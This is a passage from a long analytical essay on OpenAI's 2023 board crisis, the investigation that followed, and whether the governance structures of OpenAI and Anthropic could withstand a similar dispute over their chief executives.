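Safety still played some part in the firing. In the report he wrote for the other directors, Sutskever accused Altman of creating "an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". McCauley testified that the board had growing doubts about its oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, as long as its leaders kept the board informed.

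WilmerHale was probably right that no specific safety problem caused the firing, but "simply a breakdown in trust" leaves out why trust mattered. The directors cared about honesty partly because they could not supervise safety without it.

### The report nobody could read

OpenAI published only its own summary of WilmerHale's review. At the time, journalists wrote as if a full report existed, and OODA Loop said the lawyers had submitted one. Farrow and Marantz later found that WilmerHale had given its findings only in oral briefings. Farrow told The Verge that this shocked many people at OpenAI and that many of the legal experts he spoke to found it extraordinary. He pointed out that WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, had produced hundreds of published pages.

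The explanation may be innocent, since people speak more freely to investigators when their words won't be published, and anything in writing could have ended up in a lawsuit. But OpenAI could still have published a longer summary that addressed each of the main allegations without naming witnesses.

Accounts also differ on which directors heard the findings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the oral briefing, and Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie. Farrow thinks the answer was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. Outsiders can't check because the source is anonymous and there is no written report.

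If the source is right, the directors who have joined since March 2024 have been supervising Altman without hearing the evidence against him from the people who collected it. Farrow says some board members think the briefing should have happened.

Taylor and Summers were not obviously biased in Altman's favour. Altman had proposed them in his texts to Microsoft, but the old directors had accepted them, and Smith clearly thought Summers might turn against Altman. A bigger problem is that they had joined to calm things down. In a post on 29 November, Taylor (2023) listed "stabilizing the company" first among the board's priorities. If the committee had concluded in March that Altman should go, it would have risked another staff revolt. Taylor and Summers therefore had a strong reason to be satisfied with a conclusion that let Altman stay, though this doesn't mean that they ignored the evidence.

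Toner and McCauley did not accept that the matter was closed. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told WilmerHale that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Toner and McCauley criticised Altman again that May, and Taylor and Summers replied that they had found him "highly forthcoming". Taylor and Summers also regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues that were thoroughly examined" by WilmerHale, according to an excerpt in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*.

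This did little to answer Toner, because Taylor and Summers could speak from experience about how Altman treated their own board, while she was talking about how he had treated hers. They could hardly expect outsiders to accept the review as settling that question without seeing more of it.

### Who controlled OpenAI afterwards

Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI announced the end of the review, after about three and a half months off it. Brockman did not get his seat back. Three new directors joined with Altman: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board now had seven directors, of whom only D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman.

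Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". If Taylor was speaking for the whole board, D'Angelo had now endorsed the man he had helped fire in November. He may have done so without changing his mind about Altman's honesty, because he had seen what happened when Altman left and thought that keeping him under a larger board was the best option available.

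The board also tightened its conflict of interest policy, set up a committee on OpenAI's mission, and created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline at least addressed a real problem, because the old directors had learned much of what they knew from screenshots that Murati passed to Sutskever.

Taylor wrote in November 2023 that he intended to step away once the transition was done, but he was still the chair in May 2026. Summers left the board in November 2025 for reasons unrelated to Altman, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

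### The people who left

Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is the easiest to connect to the crisis, because he had tried to remove his boss, failed, and lost his board seat. Altman wrote after his return that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work. But Sutskever might have left anyway, since he had reportedly threatened to quit in October 2023 over Pachocki's promotion.

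OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team soon afterwards. Sutskever told the jury that its research on controlling extremely powerful AI was "the most important work for the long term". The crisis may well have contributed indirectly to the closure, because the team had lost its most senior champion. But OpenAI could have had other reasons, including money and computing power, and there is no direct evidence that it closed the team because its members had sympathised with the old board.

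Murati also left in 2024. Her complaints about Altman began before the crisis and continued after it. She testified at trial that he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear (Lopatto, 2026). She would have had this reason to leave even if the board had never fired him. The crisis may have made working together more awkward, particularly if Altman learned how much of the evidence had come from her, but her testimony suggests that she left because of the ordinary frustrations of the job.

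Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who had supported Altman's return to keep OpenAI together, left after hearing at the end of 2024 that the company was dissolving her AGI Readiness team. The team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. OpenAI let its members look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work.

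Campbell had watched OpenAI shift its focus from research toward products over several years, so the change began before November 2023. The old board might have objected to dissolving the safety teams, and Toner and McCauley probably would have. But it had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and it might have heard about the teams only after they were gone.

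## What does the reversal show about safety governance by charter?

Toner and McCauley joined OpenAI's board hoping that its way of governing itself could become a model for other AI companies. Six months after losing their seats, they wrote, "Unfortunately it didn't work," in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), an Economist article that called for government regulation. Business Insider reported that they still stood by their decision to fire Altman.

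They had lost faith in safety governance by charter, which relies on a company's founding documents, and a board bound by them, to put safety above profit.

### The theory

An AI company may have to choose between a profitable product and a safe one. Ordinary directors would feel pressure to choose profit, because shareholders elect and can replace them. OpenAI instead gave the decision to directors whom investors could not replace and who owed their legal duty to a mission. Those directors were supposed to be able to reject a profitable product if it was unsafe. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's later restructuring, says the aim was for OpenAI to "harness market forces without allowing those forces to overwhelm its charitable purpose".

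The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain why a company might need this protection even if its shareholders are decent. They call the problem "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose a company could earn more by polluting, and a bidder who plans to do so offers shareholders $10 more than each share is worth. Each shareholder would give up $30 to prevent the pollution, so they would refuse the offer if their decision alone settled the matter. But if they have only a 1 in 100 chance of changing the outcome, refusing is worth just 30 cents to them, so they sell. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins and the company pollutes against every shareholder's wishes. Directors who want to keep their jobs may therefore start polluting before any bidder appears.

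The numbers are invented, but they show why Hart and Zingales suggest moving power from shareholders to a controlling owner or a protected board. OpenAI moved about as much power away from shareholders as a company can.

OpenAI also tried to keep its directors impartial by limiting their financial interests. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that only a minority of directors could have any, and Altman counted as independent because he held no equity. Financial interest turned out to be a poor test of impartiality. Altman could hardly be neutral about his own job, and Sutskever voted to fire him despite having about $4 billion in profit participation units.

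### What the Charter required

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, a year before it set up the capped-profit company. Its best-known sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. At a charity like OpenAI, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, so members of the public generally can't enforce a duty to humanity.

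In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders". It then moved its employees into the capped-profit company and gave them a share of future profits. By Lightcap's estimate, those shares were worth an average of $32 million per person in November 2023. This created the kind of conflict OpenAI had promised to minimise, although it may have had no other way to pay people whom Google also wanted to hire.

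The charter's most specific promise is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to later agreements and did not say who would decide whether a competitor qualified.

The Charter doesn't mention the board or the chief executive. It has no rule about when to halt a release or dismiss someone, or how much evidence either decision would require. The directors' power to fire Altman came from the bylaws. The Charter gave them a purpose for using that power but never obliged them to.

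Both sides could have quoted the charter in the argument over whether OpenAI's destruction might serve its mission. Toner could have pointed out that, under the charter, OpenAI's mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI helps others achieve it. Sutskever could have answered that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect, which takes researchers and computers.

### Do money and talent defeat any charter?

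A charter binds only the company that adopts it, and an AI company's value lies largely in people who can leave. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but it could hire Altman and his team. In an early analysis, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, the law professor Tallarita (2023) compared this to buying the company without paying its shareholders.

Stricter rules would not solve this, according to Matteo Gatti's summary of the argument in the legal journal Jotwell. If a company ruled out profit completely, investors would put their money into competitors that had not. Tallarita concluded that governments would need controls like those on nuclear or biological hazards.

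*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI protected itself against the wrong people. Its investors could not vote out the board, but OpenAI had given a share of the profits to its employees and to Microsoft, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They wanted profit as much as any shareholder did, and OpenAI couldn't function without them. Employees on ordinary salaries tend to prefer a stable employer to a risky one, but a large stake gives them a reason to favour the risk.

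The reasoning about small shareholders also applies to the employee letter. One signature among 745 made almost no difference to the outcome, so an employee who cared about the board's mission could sign without feeling responsible for defeating it.

Tallarita's article came out on 5 December 2023, when the only evidence was two weeks of press reports. The Harvard chapter also relied on press reports and says it "can only speculate" about how the board misjudged its position. The court record has since supported both, especially Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer made employees' threat to leave more credible.

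Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. This is weaker evidence of change than it seems, because OpenAI had already stated its mission in the same short form in the 2018 Charter, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Altman (2026) made a clearer change in *Our principles*, where he left out both the duty to humanity and the promise to stop competing. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

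Money does not defeat every charter, however. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the company. Fried and Reiter say it was apparently responding in part to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the charity stay in control. The investors got the cap removed, but the charity kept control because public officials had a say that no one could take away by hiring people.

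Charities also control some successful companies for long periods. Eldar and Orberg (2026) write that such companies often perform strongly, which is surprising because nobody with money at stake is watching the managers. Fried and Reiter answer that the famous examples avoid conflict between the charity and outside investors. Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors, and the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk wants much the same things as its investors do. These companies show that a charity can keep control for decades, but not that it can do so while fighting the company's investors and staff.

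If the employees' stakes were the main problem, OpenAI could in theory have paid people differently. The Harvard chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents. It also considers raising cash for salaries by selling bonds that the company need not repay if it meets social goals. Both ideas have serious problems. Someone has to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted would be a bad choice. Harm might also appear long after the shares had vested. Few investors would buy the bonds.

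Regulation has an advantage over all of these because it applies to every company in the country. OpenAI's researchers could escape the nonprofit board by moving to Microsoft, but a law on dangerous models would have covered them at either company. It would also have stopped competitors from taking profitable work that a cautious company turned down.

### Did the directors waste a sound structure?

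Defenders of OpenAI's structure can point out that it worked on the first day. Four directors removed the chief executive of an $86 billion company without asking any investors. The directors then failed to explain their decision and had no dependable successor to him. On this view, the lesson is to choose more experienced directors and keep the structure.

Critics made parts of this argument within two months of the firing, when outsiders could see that the directors had lost but knew very little about why they had acted. Michael Wade and David Bach, of the Swiss business school IMD, saw "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the firing and rehiring. Sundberg (2024), in *Altman, Musk, and the dangers of superstar CEOs*, advised boards not to fire a chief executive "unless you're sure they'll stay fired".

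*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law specialists Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, argues that even a carefully designed structure is useless unless the directors do their duty. The scholars thought OpenAI's directors probably had. If the four directors feared that they could no longer supervise Altman, they were "acting responsibly" in removing him. The scholars worked mainly from OpenAI's legal documents and news coverage, so they could judge the directors' duties much better than their motives. Their argument supports the structure and the decision to fire Altman, but it doesn't settle whether the directors carried it out competently.

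OpenAI's structure encouraged some of the directors' mistakes, which is the main problem with blaming them. The Harvard chapter suggests that the board was too far removed from the daily work, and from OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, to anticipate how the staff or Microsoft would react. OpenAI had deliberately given its outside directors no share in its profits, and nothing in the structure gave them other ties to the people whose support they would need. Even Sutskever, who worked there every day, misjudged how the staff would react.

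Research on foundation-owned companies is mixed on how the foundation's directors should relate to the company. Some studies cited in the chapter favour keeping the directors separate from the company's managers, so that the managers can't win them over. Others find that these companies do best when the directors feel like owners. OpenAI's outside directors were separate enough, but they had neither the time nor the staff to behave like owners.

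A more capable board would have done better, but a company shouldn't rely heavily on this safeguard if it works only when part-time directors handle a crisis almost perfectly.

### Was safety really being tested?

The episode may be weak evidence about how safety governance works, because the directors never had to choose between profit and safety. They accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of releasing a dangerous model, and WilmerHale later found that safety concerns had not caused the firing. An employee could therefore demand Altman's return and still intend to support the board if it ever found a real danger.

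Fried and Reiter treat Altman's firing as partly about safety, but they rely largely on press reports, and their paper is dated 3 May 2026, shortly before the jury heard from Toner. They also admit that the directors may have had other reasons and that "perhaps they just did not like him".

But a board can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them and were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" his dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice reported. If she was right, the board was losing its ability to notice a conflict between profit and safety. The first sign of a dangerous model might well look like the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, with two executives disagreeing about whether anyone had said the model needed a review.

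Much of the pressure on the board also had little to do with why it fired Altman. Whatever the directors had accused him of, employees would still have owned valuable units and Microsoft would still have owned the computers OpenAI used. The episode is therefore a reasonable test of whether the board could make an unpopular firing last.

The reversal is a much worse test of whether the board could block a product. In a dispute over one model, the directors could have refused to release it and left Altman in his job, so they would not have needed a successor. The company would have lost some revenue, but employees would have kept their leader. It is hard to imagine 745 people threatening to resign over a few months' delay. The difficulty for the directors would have been finding out about the danger in time.

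### Would a clear danger have divided the staff?

Probably, though perhaps not by enough to save the board.

If the board had fired Altman over a dangerous model, the directors would have had better evidence to show people. OpenAI's engineers could not check what Altman had said to Sutskever about McCauley, but they could have checked a test in which a model helped someone make a weapon. Murati kept her distance from the firing because her complaints were about management. As the head of OpenAI's safety work, she would have found it much harder to stay neutral about such a model. Nadella would also have had to explain why Microsoft was hiring the people responsible for the model.

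Some employees were already inclined to support the board. Many of the people who didn't sign the letter worked on the Superalignment team, and Campbell supported Altman's return mainly to keep OpenAI from falling apart. If people like them had publicly defended the board on Sunday, cautious colleagues might have waited before signing.

The directors would have needed many more people than the safety researchers, though. To keep OpenAI at the 400 or so employees it had in the spring of 2023, they would have needed to keep the 25 or so who didn't sign and persuade another 375 who did, nearly half the company. They may have had to persuade fewer than that, because some signers were bluffing.

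Real dangers are also rarely so clear. Test results are open to interpretation, and some harms take years to appear. Experts disagree too. Mądry, who led a team assessing the risks of advanced AI, resigned on the day the board fired Altman. A model powerful enough to be dangerous would probably be worth a lot of money. Employees would have had more reason to worry than they did in November 2023, but also more to lose if the board held the model back.

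### Were the staff right to overrule the board?

Some writers think the board was the danger and that the staff and investors were right to stop it. Four people nearly destroyed a company that millions relied on, without explaining why, and no investor, employee or user could vote them out. *We need to democratize AI*, published in IAI News, objected that OpenAI and the rest of us were "at the mercy of just four board members' decisions".

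Most critics worry that mission-bound directors will be too weak. Fried and Reiter make the most detailed case that such directors can also do too much. They call them "agents without principals" because they act on behalf of others but answer to nobody. An ordinary board can measure its success in profit, but a mission like benefiting humanity is so open-ended that no one can reward directors for achieving it or easily show that they have failed.

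Their main comparison is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller, because they thought selling there conflicted with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the seller everything it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel permanently, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted.

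Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did the same. They endangered the investors, Altman stayed, and the researchers most concerned about safety, including Murati and Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. The first two claims are hard to dispute. The third is less certain, because Murati described her own complaints as being about management, and both she and Sutskever had other reasons to leave. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

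The staff and investors weren't accountable to the public either. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the staff's letter would have meant more if the people signing it had not been hoping to profit from the company's valuation. The board was also deliberately independent of investors. It was legally accountable to the attorneys general, but none of them could have intervened over a weekend.

Critics fairly say that the directors should have explained themselves, but that supports a public hearing or an outside review more than it supports letting employees with billions of dollars at stake decide the outcome. The IAI News article argued for a form of governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests, not for leaving the decision to employees.

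### The right to decide and the means to act

Tallarita draws on a theory of contracts that helps explain why the board's authority gave it so little power. No contract can cover every situation, so someone, usually the owner, must have the right to decide whatever it leaves out. If a factory's owner and manager disagree about something their contract doesn't cover, the owner can lock the manager out, perhaps losing a talented person but keeping the machines.

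Tallarita worried that this might fail with AI because nobody could switch off an uncontrollable system. It failed at OpenAI instead because the charity owned very little that it could lock. The directors had the final say over the company, but its most valuable parts could continue elsewhere.

The Charter and the bylaws gave the directors the right to decide, but could not provide staff, money, computing or public trust. The directors needed people to believe that they had good reasons, and their legal duty to humanity did not convince anyone that they did.

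This weakness grew as OpenAI succeeded. In 2017 it was a charity with a few researchers and some donors, and it had little to fear from a mass resignation organised by investors. Its Charter said it must stay at the cutting edge, and to do so it then took on billions of dollars, hundreds of highly paid employees and a single supplier of computing. Each made OpenAI better able to build AGI but also gave someone else leverage over the board.

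### How much can one case show?

OpenAI's case shows that a mission, a disinterested board majority and the legal right to fire the chief executive are not enough to make a firing last. OpenAI had all three when its board fired Altman, if we count him as disinterested, but the firing lasted five days.

The reversal can't show that every board like OpenAI's will fail. Fried and Reiter know of only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where investors had no way to remove mission-bound directors whose aims conflicted sharply with theirs, and both suffered a public breakdown. But if each such company had only an even chance of breaking down, both would still do so a quarter of the time. Ben & Jerry's lasted about 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI lasted more than four with outside investors, so together they had one breakdown for roughly every 13 years of operation.

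The successes are also harder to see, because a board may prevent many bad decisions privately without anyone outside hearing about them. For two decades, Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disagreements in private. At OpenAI, Altman dropped his planned donation to Hurd's campaign after three directors objected, and the episode became public only because of a lawsuit.

Toner and McCauley generalized from one case when they wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. They were right about its legal structure, since few boards have had so much formal authority over a company with outside investors. But other conditions made self-governance unusually difficult at OpenAI. It had one supplier of computing, a chief executive with powerful friends, and employees who were about to sell their units and whom competitors wanted to hire.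 A board with the same powers might do much better at a company that had several computing suppliers and paid its staff mostly in salary.

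## Would the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic hold in a similar dispute today?

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic could still lawfully fire their chief executives, though either would probably struggle to make the decision last if most of the staff objected. But OpenAI's directors are much better placed to stop a product than they were in 2023. Anthropic has a weakness that OpenAI never had, because its founders and employees may be able to lawfully overrule the people who protect its mission.

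### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit above it became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI set out most of the terms in an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares, only its board can appoint the corporation's directors.

The Foundation can also remove those directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the Foundation's power to appoint them "sole" but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them, and neither does the California agreement. Someone else may therefore also be able to remove a director, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

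The Foundation's control doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. Microsoft owned 27% after the restructuring, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The Foundation owned 26%, and Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (2026) still gave that figure in November 2026. Either stake could have shrunk if OpenAI has sold new shares since.

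Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, one of the nonprofit law specialists who defended the old board's decision, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI must train them every year in their separate duties on the two boards, but the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers give the training.

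Delaware required the Foundation to have, by October 2026, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Both can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board did try to when it fired Altman in November 2023, but Weissman's doubt is reasonable because the current directors have not publicly overruled Altman on anything important.

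### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' interests.

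A committee that distrusts a model can now block it without firing anyone, which is the biggest improvement since 2023. Kolter also receives everything the company's directors receive, including any further safety information.

The committee still depends on what the company tells it. Kolter might not hear about a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo unless one of the executives involved told him.

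The new rules would also help less in a dispute about honesty. In 2023 the directors owed their duty to the mission in every decision. Today the company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security, and must otherwise balance it against shareholders' interests. WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not caused Altman's firing. If a future board decided that a similar dispute was not about safety, the company's directors would have to weigh investors' losses before firing anyone. The Foundation's directors would not have to, so they might support a firing that the company's directors opposed, and might have to replace those directors first.

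### What the attorneys general can do

The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or any loss of its right to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

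Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". She has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", as Not For Private Gain noted in an update on the restructuring.

These powers protect the Foundation's control of OpenAI but not the seats of particular directors. In 2023 the nonprofit kept control throughout. Its directors gave up their seats to people they had elected, and nothing on California's list would have required them to tell Bonta. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, which might include replacing most of a board, but Jennings would have had only a few days to respond.

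The terms may also change. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which in practice means four of seven.

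The company listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 with five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of general shareholder votes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
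| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Anthropic's seven founders have a majority of the general votes but own about 10% of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, into a fund for public causes, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion.

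The listing did not affect the trust's four seats, but it changed who fills the other three. In early October, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The founders can now decide all three elections, so the investors have lost their seat.

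The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. It is also unclear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law and AI specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

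Frazier called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In August 2026 one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that Cuéllar acted improperly, but trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its management, even if they own no shares.

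### How the trust could lose its powers

Anthropic's trust was designed so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes this power as a safeguard against bad trustees. The required majority would rise over time.

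Fortune reported that Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic was a better model than OpenAI because its investors had a way out if the trustees behaved destructively.

For years outsiders could not check how the safeguard worked. loops found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for overriding the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trustees agreed. Any override therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, also complained about undisclosed rules a few days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

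After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. An earlier Business Standard article, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described the employees' planned shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

If Mowshowitz is right, the main power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to people who work at Anthropic. This protects the trustees from Amazon and Google, but not from a staff revolt. Unlike OpenAI's 745 signatories, who had leverage but no vote, Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders to overrule the trust lawfully.

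Whether this is a flaw depends on which failure seems more likely. The founders might be a sensible check on reckless trustees, because they chose a mission that could cost them money and have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. But they would be a poor check if the trustees' complaint was about one of the founders.

The founders will lose their special share, and with it their majority, once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days. The board would then split into three classes serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for new shareholders to take control quickly.

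### How much have AI companies promised in writing?

A company's written safety policy can also strengthen its board, because directors can point to a rule that the chief executive broke. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk.

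Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised far more without devising new commitments.

Stelling and colleagues counted board oversight as part of risk governance, along with audits, internal challenge and decision-making. The median score for governance was 20%, while a company that copied all the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could make or veto such decisions.

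The scores measure what companies had written down, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. But directors facing a hostile staff need wording they can quote. A promise that the company "may consider" a pause would help them little, because an executive who considered a pause and rejected it would have kept the promise.

### If the same thing happened again

If the people responsible for OpenAI's or Anthropic's mission stopped believing the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, some of the old weaknesses would matter less, but there would be new ones.

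| Weakness | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors can stop a product only by confronting the chief executive | Reduced by the safety committee | Unclear |
| One company supplies all the computing | Reduced | Not a problem, as it has several large partners |
| The mission's guardians have little money of their own | Reduced by the Foundation's 26% stake | Remains, since the trust's share pays nothing |
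| Staff can leave together | Remains | Remains |
| Directors sit on both sides of the supervision | New | Not applicable |
| Insiders can lawfully overrule the mission's guardians | No | New, if the founders and employees agree |
| The share price reacts within minutes | Not unless it lists | New |

Because of its stake, the Foundation can now afford its own lawyers and researchers, but it would also lose a great deal of money if firing the chief executive damaged the company.

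### Who could fire the chief executive?

At OpenAI, a majority of the company's directors could presumably dismiss the chief executive, as at most corporations. If they refused, a majority of the Foundation's directors could replace them with people who would. Because so many people sit on both boards, the Foundation's directors would often have to remove themselves or their closest colleagues from the company's board. Kolter and Christiano vote on the Foundation's board but could not vote on the dismissal itself.

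At Anthropic, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei. If they refused, the trustees could replace them. But the trustees left one of those four board seats empty from May 2026 until at least October. With three directors on each side, a vote to fire Amodei could have ended in a tie, which would have left him in his job. The certificate then in force let him break most ties, but not one in which he had a conflict of interest. The vacancy would have made it harder to fire him, whereas vacancies on OpenAI's board in 2023 made it possible to fire Altman.

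Anthropic's trustees also couldn't remove the company's leaders from its board, as OpenAI's four directors did with Altman and Brockman. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, hold seats that the trust doesn't control, so both would still be directors after the vote.

The other founders would then matter a great deal, because the founders' special share follows the wishes of most of the seven. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A quarrel among the founders could therefore give ordinary investors the deciding vote on general shareholder matters, probably while the share price was falling. Anthropic had warned those investors before they bought shares of decisions "that may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders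 to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. OpenAI's investors had received a similar warning and still lobbied for Altman.

### Where could the staff go?

Researchers at both companies could still quit freely and find work quickly. Anthropic's seven founders all left OpenAI in 2020 and started a rival, so directors would have good reason to believe a threat by most of them to leave again.

A promise to hire everyone would cost far more today than Microsoft's would have. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion in October 2026. Replacing just 2% of that value would cost a rival $30 billion, compared with the $25 billion Microsoft estimated for nearly all of OpenAI's staff.

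However, a rival hiring employees from a listed company may need to compensate them only for their unvested shares, because they can normally keep their vested shares and sell them after they leave. OpenAI's staff had no assurance in 2023 that they could do this.

A listing also means that employees no longer depend on a single sale, as OpenAI's employees did. But they often have to wait several months before they can sell. If a board fired the chief executive during that time, employees would be unable to sell as the price fell, and they might be as angry as OpenAI's were. Once they could sell freely, some would sell much of their stake and have less to lose.

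### Who supplies the computing and the money?

OpenAI no longer has to get all its computing from Microsoft, so Microsoft could not do quite as much harm by being unhelpful.

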